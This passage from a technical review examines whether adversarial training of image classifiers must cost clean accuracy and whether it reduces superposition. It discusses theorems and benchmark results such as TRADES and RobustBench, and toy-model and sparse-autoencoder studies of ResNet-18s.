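| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy when the weak features shift by 0.06 | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible weighting of all features | 99.95% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% | 2.6% |
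| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Between these extremes, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. These limits hold for any kind of classifier and any amount of training data, so a larger network or more examples wouldn't raise them. The weak features are non-robust features, as defined in the previous section, and a classifier can't exceed 95% clean accuracy without them.

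The size of the attack matters. If the attacker can change each feature by only 0.01, the average of the weak features is still 97.7% accurate, which is better than the strong feature. At 0.02, its accuracy falls to 84.1%. The theorem covers only attackers who can move an input from the centre of one class to the centre of the other.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that such an attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition. The objection is strong in the worked example. After the attack, the weak features typically favour the wrong class by odds of about 65 million to one, while the strong feature favours the right class by only 19 to one, so even someone who knew exactly how the data arose would choose the wrong class. An adversarial example is supposed to preserve the true label, but here the attacker has changed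 nearly all the evidence for it.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors a classifier makes under attack into two kinds:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across its decision boundary with a change no larger than ε. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5% against twenty steps of PGD.

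Zhang and colleagues illustrated the conflict between accuracy and robustness with a line divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between the negative and positive classes. A perfect classifier puts a boundary at the edge of every stripe. Its natural error is zero, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive has no boundary. It is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

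The equation itself doesn't imply a trade-off. If a wide enough gap separated the classes, a boundary down the middle of it would make both errors zero, but the stripes leave no gap between them.

Zhang and colleagues turned the decomposition into a training method called TRADES. For a classifier whose score f is positive for one class and negative for the other, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\{\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) + \max_{X'\in B(X,\varepsilon)}\phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big\}$$

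where φ is a loss that is high when its argument is negative. The first term penalises wrong answers on unchanged inputs. For the second, an attack looks for the perturbed input X′ whose score disagrees most with the score of X, and training reduces the disagreement. Unlike the loss in ordinary adversarial training, the second term doesn't involve the correct label Y, only the model's own answer. The number λ sets the balance. In the striped example, a very large λ leads to the perfect but fragile classifier and a very small one to the classifier that calls everything positive.

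RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust models with AutoAttack, lists models trained with both methods, using the same architecture and almost the same limit on perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' model has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy, while the TRADES model has 84.92% and 53.08%. The TRADES model's clean accuracy is therefore about 2 points lower, and its robust accuracy about 9 points higher.

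Increasing the weight on the second term doesn't always increase robustness. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with different weights on that term. Raising the weight from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% with a weight of 3 and then fell slightly, so networks trained with weights above 3 were worse on both measures.

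### Are the classes far enough apart?

The Tsipras task and the stripes both involve classes that overlap or touch. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether image classes overlap or touch too. For every training image in four datasets, they found the closest image with a different label, measuring distance by the largest difference in any one pixel value.

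In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images with different labels differed by 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 54 steps out of 255. The usual perturbation budget is 8 steps. The smallest separation was about three times the budget for SVHN, seven times for MNIST and 36 times for Restricted ImageNet. To get these figures, Yang and colleagues had to remove a few duplicated or very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Test images were at least as far from training images with a different label.

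They then proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate under every perturbation smaller than r. This classifier measures the distance from the input to each class and chooses the nearest. An unperturbed input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a perturbation smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier's answer doesn't change. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 27/255, more than three times the perturbation size usually allowed.

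This proves that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it. The classifier depends on having every image that belongs to each class. With only the training images, it would give a new image the label of the most similar training image. It could then misclassify a new photograph of a cat that is far from every training image with a different label, because the photograph may be even farther from every training image of a cat. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only the images in the datasets, and that the theorem does not show how to train such a network.

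Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They pointed out that even if a perfect robust classifier exists for some dataset, the best current models may get some of their accuracy from non-robust features, and would then lose accuracy when robust training stops them from using those features.

Yang and colleagues' own experiments suggest that robust networks generalise badly. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 93% of its training images correctly under attack, but only 44% of test images. Without an attack, the figures were 99.8% and 83.5%, compared with 100% and 93.8% for a standard network. The adversarially trained network had evidently learned to classify its training images almost robustly, but this robustness did not carry over to new images.

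They tried to narrow the gap with dropout, which switches off random units during training so that a network can't depend on any one. On SVHN, dropout raised a TRADES network's robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% and its clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%, still below the 96.7% of a standard network with dropout. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10, where the most accurate robust network reached only 86.4%, against 93.9% for a standard one.

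### Does more data remove the cost?

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, argue that robust models lose accuracy because training data is finite. They reason that people can't see the perturbations, so a person is a classifier that is both robust and accurate. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier responded to this argument by noting that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle features that people ignore.

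A small linear model shows how correctly labelled extra examples can make a model worse. Suppose the true output is a weighted sum of three inputs, with weights (1, 0, θ), and the only training example is (0, 0, 1). This example determines the third weight. Training finds the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets the first two to zero, which is correct only for the second.

Adding the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1, forces the first two weights to add up to 1. The smallest pair that does so is (0.5, 0.5). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further from its own. If the first input has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. With enough varied examples, the data would determine all three weights and the problem would disappear.

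Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples that constrain a model in some directions but may increase its error in others. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between adversarial and standard training shrank as the number of labelled images grew.

Tsipras and colleagues had reported what looks like the opposite. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but began to reduce it when there were more. A theoretical result by Min and others (2020), which Raghunathan and colleagues describe, allows for both findings. With more data, the accuracy gap first widens and then closes if perturbations are small, but it never closes if they are large enough to change the true label, as in the Tsipras task.

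Unlabelled images can substitute for some of the missing data. In robust self-training, researchers train a standard model, use it to label many extra images, and then adversarially train a new model on all the images. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the new model's clean error is no higher than the standard model's and doesn't rise under attack. On CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 extra images and a 20-step attack.

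| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images helped the standard model too. Comparing like with like, they reduced the cost from 7.9 points to 4.6.

Wu and colleagues' experiments with synthetic data support the same conclusion. A vision transformer adversarially trained on the CIFAR-10 training set alone reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. When 90% of its training images came from a pool of 50 million made by a diffusion model, the figures were 94.4% and 73.8%. Vision transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so the gain would probably be smaller for other designs.

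Training against some perturbations did not lower clean accuracy in the first place. Raghunathan and colleagues also trained networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and reached 95.8% with robust self-training.

Data may not fully explain the loss of accuracy. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, attribute part of it to how adversarial training treats images near the decision boundary. They identified the CIFAR-10 training images whose predicted class an attack could change with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget, and weakened or removed the perturbations for those images only. Robustness hardly changed, and suitably weakened perturbations improved clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations for the other images made the network much less robust. Standard adversarial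 training therefore seems to lose some accuracy without gaining robustness in return.

### A limit on the cost

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved an upper limit on how far robust training can move a decision boundary. They compared A₀, the region that the Bayes-optimal classifier assigns to one of two classes, with A_ε, the region that the best classifier under attack assigns to it. Their measure of accuracy is the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space,

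$$d_H(A_\varepsilon, A_0) \le \begin{cases} C\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the ideal boundary may have corners}\\ C\,\varepsilon & \text{if it is smooth}\end{cases}$$

Halving the budget therefore halves the limit for a smooth boundary, but reduces it by only 29% for a boundary with corners. The robust classifier gives worse answers than the ideal one only in the strip between their two boundaries. For small ε the classes are almost equally likely there, so it loses little accuracy.

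The result assumes that the classifier can take any shape, that the inputs of each class have a continuous probability density, and that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other with distance from the ideal boundary. It also holds for finite data, but the required number of examples grows at least as fast as (1/ε) raised to the power 1.5d, where d is the number of dimensions. For images the size of CIFAR-10's and ε = 8/255, that number has more than 6,900 digits, so the theorem can't be used to predict the results of training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images.

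Morris and colleagues contrast their result with work on simple classifiers, and describe the Tsipras theorem as one about linear classifiers. But the proof above applies to all classifiers, so flexibility can't explain the difference between the two results, which comes from the data and the budget.

| Result | How the classes lie | Attacker's budget | Training data | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
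| Tsipras and colleagues | Overlapping | At least the distance between the class means | Unlimited | Unavoidable |
| Yang and colleagues | At least 2r apart | Up to r | Complete knowledge of each class | None |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Labels follow an exact rule | Never changes the true label | Few labelled examples | Possible, but removable with unlabelled data |
| Morris and colleagues | Overlapping, with continuous densities | Small | Unlimited, or an enormous finite number | At most a small shift of the boundary |

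The Tsipras task also does not meet the assumptions of Morris and colleagues, because its strong feature takes only two values and so has no density. Even if it did, their limit might be too loose to rule anything out with 10,000 dimensions and a budget of 0.06, because their constant C grows in proportion to the number of dimensions when the boundary is smooth.

For photographs and the usual perturbation sizes, Yang and colleagues' assumptions look closer to the truth than Tsipras and colleagues', because a change of 8/255 rarely alters what a person would call the object. This is a reason to think the loss of accuracy isn't inherent in the task, though it doesn't show how much data or what kind of training would remove it.

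### How large is the gap today?

Papers on robust models often don't report how accurate a comparable standard model is. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that accuracy for 186 robust models from RobustBench, including the three groups below. Gaps are in percentage points of clean accuracy.

| | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust models | 98 | 38 | 30 |
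| Average gap to a standard model of the same or a similar design | 7.6 | 17.5 | 8.5 |
| The same, exact matches only | 7.9 | 14.0 | 8.5 |
| Average gap to the best standard model | 12.0 | 29.5 | 17.9 |
| Average gap to the best standard model, ten most robust models | 5.9 | 21.2 | 13.1 |

Against the weaker ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the average gap to a similar design was only 3.5 points.

Comparing robust and standard models of the same design is the best way to estimate how much accuracy adversarial training loses, but the estimate could be too high or too low. It may be too high because the averages include models from as early as 2018. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. It may be too low because Bunzel took the standard accuracies from published papers and model collections, and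 for ImageNet deliberately used the original training recipes instead of improved ones. Many robust CIFAR models also learned from millions of synthetic images, which could have helped the standard models too.

As of April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. It is a very large network trained with 300 million synthetic images. The leaderboard's standard model, a much smaller network of the same family, has 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy. The gap of about one point in clean accuracy understates the difference between robust and standard models, since the best standard classifiers reach 99.5%.

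On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the most robust entry on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, while the best standard model has 96.08% clean accuracy. For ImageNet, Bunzel gives 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy for the most robust entry, and 91.0% clean accuracy for the best standard model.

The ImageNet robust accuracy may be overestimated. That entry uses a technique called MeanSparse, and attacks adapted to it lowered the robust accuracy of MeanSparse entries for the other two datasets by 2 to 3 points. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites such attacks where AutoAttack might overestimate robustness.

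Wu and colleagues' largest vision transformer beat the leaderboard's top entries for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 on both clean and robust accuracy. It reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that a large vision transformer trained on the DataComp-1B dataset raised the record for ℓ∞ robust accuracy by 11.4 points. Robust and clean accuracy have thus risen together as data and models have grown, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off between them.

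### Choosing a robust model because it is easier to interpret

A person who chooses a robust model for its legibility accepts lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. With the average ImageNet gap, the robust model misclassifies about 27 of every 100 images, compared with 18 for a standard model. Yang and colleagues note that a self-driving car will encounter mostly ordinary street signs and very few adversarial ones. If nobody is attacking the system, legibility is the main benefit the owner gets from accepting the extra mistakes. Yang and colleagues also warn that average accuracy can hide failures on rare classes, so the owner would need to check accuracy for each class.

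The usual budgets are meant for testing security, and legible gradients may need much smaller ones. Tsipras and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network had 92.2% clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.6% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. In the experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues described earlier, a budget of 1/255 was enough for aligned gradients and did not reduce accuracy. Training on a mixture of unchanged and attacked images can also recover some clean accuracy. At 8/255, it raised the clean accuracy of Tsipras and colleagues' network from 79.6% to 84.7%, but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. The small-budget results concern gradients, and stronger training might be needed to make internal units and circuits legible.

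Robust models may lose accuracy for several reasons, and the reason affects whether better methods can restore it without making the models less legible. If the lost accuracy came from predictive patterns that people can't recognise, a model that recovers it by using those patterns will be less legible. If the cause is a shortage of training data, more data could make robust models accurate while keeping them legible. Robust networks may also lose accuracy because they use less superposition and so have room for fewer features.

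Some of the most accurate entries on RobustBench address this trade-off by combining a robust network with a standard one. On CIFAR-100, two such systems have clean accuracies of 83.1% and 85.2%, 8 to 10 points above the most robust single network, and robust accuracies of 41.8% and 38.7%. This approach is attractive for security but less so for interpretation, because any explanation of the system must also cover the standard network's contribution to its answers.

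One could also study a robust model and deploy a standard one. That avoids the loss of accuracy, but the explanation then describes a different model from the one in use. It applies to the deployed model only as far as the two models work the same way, and the standard model's extra accuracy may come from features that the robust model lacks.

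## Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

In small artificial networks, adversarial training reduces superposition. Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image classifier. Two indirect measures have been tried on robust and standard versions of ResNet-18, and they seem to disagree. One suggests that robust networks represent fewer features than standard ones, and the other suggests that their deep layers represent up to four times as many.

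If adversarial training did reduce superposition in real classifiers, individual units in robust networks should be easier to interpret, though the networks would be able to represent fewer features.

### How interference could help an attacker

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues squeeze a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx, then try to rebuild the original as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of biases. Each column wᵢ of W is the direction that represents feature i. If the directions have length 1, then before the bias and the ReLU the rebuilt value of feature i is

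$$x_i + \sum_{j\ne i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j$$

Without superposition, the feature directions are at right angles, so every overlap wᵢ·wⱼ (i ≠ j) is zero and the reading for feature i depends only on that feature. Superposition makes some overlaps nonzero, so the reading weights the features by something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …). The ε entries are the interference, and each gives an attacker another input that can change the reading.

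Suppose a network represents 100 features in 20 dimensions. The typical overlap between two feature directions then can't be much below 0.2, so assume the target feature's overlap with each of the other 99 is either 0.2 or −0.2. On an ordinary input, perhaps three other features are active, each with a value of 0.5. They add at most 3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 to the target's reading, which a bias of −0.3 followed by a ReLU removes. An attacker can instead change all 99 other features by only 0.05 each, raising those with positive overlaps and lowering the rest. This raises the target's reading by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 1, far more than the bias can remove, even though the target's own value hasn't changed.

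How much the overlaps help the attacker depends on the norm. If the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.05, attacking the target feature alone moves its reading by 0.05, and attacking all the features moves it about 21 times as far. If the limit is on the ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation, the best attack that uses the overlaps moves the reading only 2.2 times as far as the best attack on the target alone. The toy experiments below mostly use ℓ2 limits.

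This argument applies Goodfellow and colleagues' point about weighted sums to features instead of pixels. The dense mixtures that Allen-Zhu and Li describe can be attacked in the same way, even though the basic patterns in their theory are orthogonal. A network can therefore be vulnerable to attacks that add up many tiny contributions without having any superposition.

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea with perturbations up to a tenth of the average input's ℓ2 norm. Gradient attacks worked poorly because the ReLUs output zero on most inputs, which leaves no gradient to follow, so they calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used the most effective one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

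They also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the attacks were as large as 80% of the input's norm. They hesitated to guess how much of this applies to real networks. One reason for caution is that the attacker in the toy model sets the feature values directly, while someone attacking an image classifier can change only the pixels and may not be able to push 99 internal features in 99 chosen directions at once.

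### Adversarial training in toy networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They used the same kind of toy network, with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units. To measure superposition, they divided the sum of the squared weights by the number of hidden units. Each represented feature has a direction of length about 1, so the result is roughly the number of represented features per dimension.

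Gorton and Lewis first varied superposition and observed vulnerability. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was present in the data from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, as Elhage and colleagues had found, and networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. With Elhage and colleagues' attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. With a one-step gradient attack, vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs with opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis list this dip among their unexplained findings.

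Changing how often features appear also changes the inputs the attacker starts from, so this experiment doesn't vary superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis expect the different inputs to make networks with rarer features look more robust, which would hide the effect rather than create it.

They then tested how robustness affects superposition by training new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, with perturbations a tenth of the input's norm. At the same feature frequency, the adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension. In one pair of networks they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard network as in the robust one. Attacked inputs activated many overlapping features in the standard network. In the robust network, they activated only a few, about as many as clean inputs did.

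The robust networks arranged their remaining features in geometric patterns very similar to those in the standard networks. The robust networks were also often harder to attack than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements are easier to exploit than others. If so, the number of features per dimension can't fully explain vulnerability to attack, even in a toy network.

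### Does a robust toy network drop the non-robust features?

Gorton and Lewis did not establish why adversarial training would lead a network to represent fewer features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes the network discard non-robust features, which leaves it fewer features to represent.

To test this, Elimadi randomly split the same toy network's 100 features into two groups, multiplying the values of 30 "robust" features by 6.0 and those of 70 "non-robust" features by 0.2. At all four feature frequencies tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. A standard network dropped none when features were active 10% or 12% of the time.

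The choice of sizes nearly guarantees the perfect match, which makes it less impressive. When features are active 10% of the time, an active robust feature in Elimadi's data has a value of about 5.7 and an active non-robust one about 0.19. About three robust features are active at once, so the average input has a norm of about 9.5. The attacker may change the input by a tenth of that, or 0.95, which is five times the value of an active non-robust feature but a sixth of the value of an active robust one.

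The training loss is the squared reconstruction error. If the network reproduces a non-robust feature accurately, an attacker who uses the whole perturbation budget on it adds about 0.95² ≈ 0.9 to the loss. Dropping the feature adds about 0.19² ≈ 0.04, and only on the tenth of inputs where it is active. Almost any method that lowers the loss under attack would therefore drop such a feature.

Elimadi also chose feature frequencies of 10% to 22% because the robust network consistently dropped more features than the other network in that range. Both networks dropped most features that were active more than about 30% of the time and kept all features that were active less than 2% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that dropping fragile features can reduce superposition, but not how often this happens.

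Elimadi's own first experiment suggests that this can't be the general explanation. All 100 features followed the same distribution, as they did for Gorton and Lewis, so none was more fragile than another before training. The adversarially trained network still dropped more features than the standard one, and which ones it dropped must have depended on how training happened to arrange them.

Elimadi proposes harmful interference as a second reason why models drop features, and reports that the dropped features overlapped with the others in more harmful ways than the kept ones did. This result is hard to interpret because a feature counts as dropped when its direction has a length below 0.01, and Elimadi rescaled the directions before comparing them. The comparison may therefore reflect little more than noise in weights that are almost zero.

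"Non-robust" also has a narrower meaning here than in the work of Ilyas and colleagues, where non-robust features predict a label. The toy network has no labels to predict, and Elimadi acknowledges that a small amplitude only approximates the original idea.

### Predicting attacks from the arrangement of features

If attacks exploit interference, someone who knows how a network arranges its features should be able to predict the attacks. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this in the final layer of a classifier, where the feature directions are easy to find. The layer has a list of weights w_c for each class c, and the class's score is w_c·h, where h is the activation of the previous layer. If each class is treated as a feature, w_c is its direction. When there are more classes than dimensions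 in h, these directions must overlap.

They began with an artificial task. Each input contains some evidence for each of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. A linear network compresses the input to m numbers, h = W_e x, and computes the class scores from those. The team could recompute the correct answer after every perturbation, so an attack counted as successful only if the network was really wrong. For an attack from class s to class t, the best perturbation of a given ℓ2 size is

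$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

In this task the network learned to represent the evidence for each class along roughly the same direction it used to score that class. The attack therefore changes the evidence for class i in proportion to wᵢ·(w_t − w_s).

For example, put class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1), and consider an attack from class 1 to class 2, which moves along w₂ − w₁ = (−1, 1). If a third class is at (0.71, 0.71), its direction is at right angles to the attack, so the evidence for it doesn't change. If the third class is at (0.71, −0.71), the dot product with the attack direction is −1.41. The attack then lowers the evidence for class 3 by more than it lowers the evidence for class 1, although class 3 is neither the right answer nor the target. Both cases use two dimensions, so the different effects on class 3 come from how the features are arranged.

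The perturbations PGD found nearly matched the predicted ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). This is weak evidence about superposition, since PGD follows the gradient and the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores in a linear network. The formula would hold without superposition too. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula alone does not identify superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

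The controls are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. When certain classes were more likely to have evidence in the same input, separately trained networks arranged their features more alike, and the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%.

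An independent replication reproduced these patterns, although some accuracies differed by up to 19 percentage points. In the replication, random perturbations that happened to fool the network also pointed partly in the predicted direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.21 to 0.64. Some of the agreement between PGD and the formula would therefore occur with any successful attack.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer inserted before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how far the perturbation pushed the image towards every class, and compared this with the pattern predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original and target classes, which would have matched automatically. In one attack that changed the model's prediction from "truck" to "car", the perturbation also lowered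 the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between the measured and predicted patterns was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class.

Removing the need for overlap did not make these networks much harder to attack.

| Dimensions before the ten class scores | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ℓ∞ budget 2/255 |
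|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

In these figures, clean accuracy rose steeply while accuracy under attack hardly moved, which the team cites as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is not just a symptom of a network being too small. But the figures also show that overlap between classes in the final layer explains little of how vulnerable these transformers are. The overlap affects which perturbations work best, but when it is mostly gone, attacks work nearly as well by other means. These might include interference in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary, and they leave the effects of adversarial training to future work.

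### Sparse autoencoders on robust ResNet-18s

Studying superposition in the intermediate layers of a real classifier requires first finding the features. To do this, Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet-18s, one standard and the others adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. Their main autoencoders had to reconstruct each activation from a fixed number of active features (8, 16 or 32). At each number, reconstruction error was lower for more robust networks.

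They took this as a sign of less superposition. A layer that packs in more features gives the autoencoder more to learn and probably has more features active on each image. An autoencoder limited to 16 active features has to leave some out or substitute one feature for another.

But an autoencoder can also do better for reasons unrelated to superposition. Suppose neither network has superposition, but the robust network's activations vary along 30 directions and the standard network's along 300. An autoencoder with 32 active features could reconstruct the robust network's activations almost perfectly, but would do badly on the standard network's if many of the 300 directions varied at once. Such a difference is plausible because adversarial training removes responses to many changes in the input. Gorton and Lewis rescaled the activations to a standard mean and spread before training the autoencoders,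 but this does not equalize the number of directions.

They wrote that they had no hypothesis for what else could lower the error. One possible cause is fewer directions of variation. Shi and colleagues also consider the lack of tests for such alternatives a limitation of the result.

In another experiment, Gorton and Lewis counted how many autoencoder features were active on clean and attacked images, using 100,000 images for each condition.

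| Part of ResNet-18 | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

PGD raised the number of active features 2.8-fold in the last stage. This fits the idea that an attack perturbs many features at once and the effects accumulate from layer to layer. However, the autoencoders were trained on unattacked images and may need more features to reconstruct any unfamiliar activation. Comparing PGD images with other unusual images, such as heavily distorted ones, would help separate the two explanations. The one-step attack barely changed the number of active features in the last stage. Such attacks often fool standard networks too, so an attack may not need a large increase in active features to succeed.

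Stevinson and colleagues tested whether autoencoders trained on clean images miss what an attacker changed. They replaced the activations at one layer of a CLIP image encoder with an autoencoder's reconstruction and let the encoder continue from there. On images where the attack had succeeded, this restored accuracy to at most 11%, so the reconstruction kept most of the attack's effect.

### Counting features with entropy

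Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, carried out part of Bereska's 2024 research plan with a new measure of superposition. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer, run many inputs through it, and compute the share pᵢ of the total activation that belongs to each autoencoder feature. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and dividing it by the number of neurons N gives their measure of superposition:

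$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

If four features each account for a quarter of the activation, F is 4. If one accounts for 70% and the other three for 10% each, F is about 2.6. Features that are rarely or weakly active therefore add little to F. If ψ is above 1, the layer has more effective features than neurons, so features have to share neurons.

In toy networks that stored 20 features in 5 neurons, the ψ values Bereska and colleagues obtained from autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with those calculated directly from the weights. But the feature count depends on the autoencoder's settings. When the penalty on active features was weak, the count kept growing as the dictionary grew, because the autoencoder split single features into several. The team therefore advises using the measure to compare networks under identical settings, not as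 a literal count.

They compared networks trained with different PGD budgets on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The effect of adversarial training on F depended on the task and the size of the network. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should have reduced F in every case.

- **Task difficulty.** When networks had to distinguish only two classes, adversarial training raised the count to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes it lowered the count by up to 60%. The effect shifted further towards reduction on Fashion-MNIST, which is harder than MNIST.
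- **Network size.** On MNIST, one-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features however many classes there were. Networks with 512 hidden units gained features even with ten classes.
- **Depth.** In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the count fell by up to 50% in the early layers, stayed about the same in the middle, and rose up to fourfold in the deep layers. When the team made the network a quarter as wide, the rise in the deep layers disappeared.

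Bereska and colleagues describe two regimes. In the "abundance" regime, the network has spare capacity and adds features that help it resist attacks. In the "scarcity" regime, it lacks spare capacity and keeps fewer features. These regimes describe the overall trend well, but not every result. In some cases, moderate adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it below its starting level. Some two-class networks also had fewer features than three-class ones.

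Gorton and Lewis suggest that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, robustness unavoidably reduces how much a network can represent. But Bereska and colleagues' results in the abundance regime suggest that a large enough network could become robust while representing more. That would fit the finding that robust and clean accuracy have risen together as models and datasets have grown.

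Like reconstruction error, the entropy count can change for reasons other than superposition. The autoencoder's training loss adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty proportional to the size of the active features. Doubling every activation quadruples the first term but only doubles the second, so the penalty suppresses fewer features. If adversarial training changes the scale of a layer's activations, the count can therefore change even when superposition doesn't, unless one rescales the activations first.

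### Do the two ResNet-18 results conflict?

| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CIFAR-10, 10 classes |
| What they measured | Reconstruction error with a fixed number of active features | How many features share the activation, and how evenly |
| Effect of adversarial training | Error falls | Count falls in early layers and rises in deep ones |

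These results probably don't conflict, partly because the tasks differ. A ResNet-18 has to separate a hundred times as many classes on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, so Bereska and colleagues' account would place the ImageNet networks nearer the scarcity regime, where adversarial training reduces superposition. The same account fits the reduction that Gorton and Lewis found in toy networks, which are also short of capacity, with only 20 hidden units for 100 features.

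The other reason is that the two measures can move in opposite directions for the same pair of networks. Suppose a layer uses 100 features equally often in a standard network, with 20 active per image, and 400 features equally often in a robust network, with 8 active per image. An autoencoder allowed 8 active features will rebuild the robust network's activations better, which Gorton and Lewis would read as less superposition. But the entropy count will be four times as high in the robust network, which Bereska and colleagues would read as more superposition.

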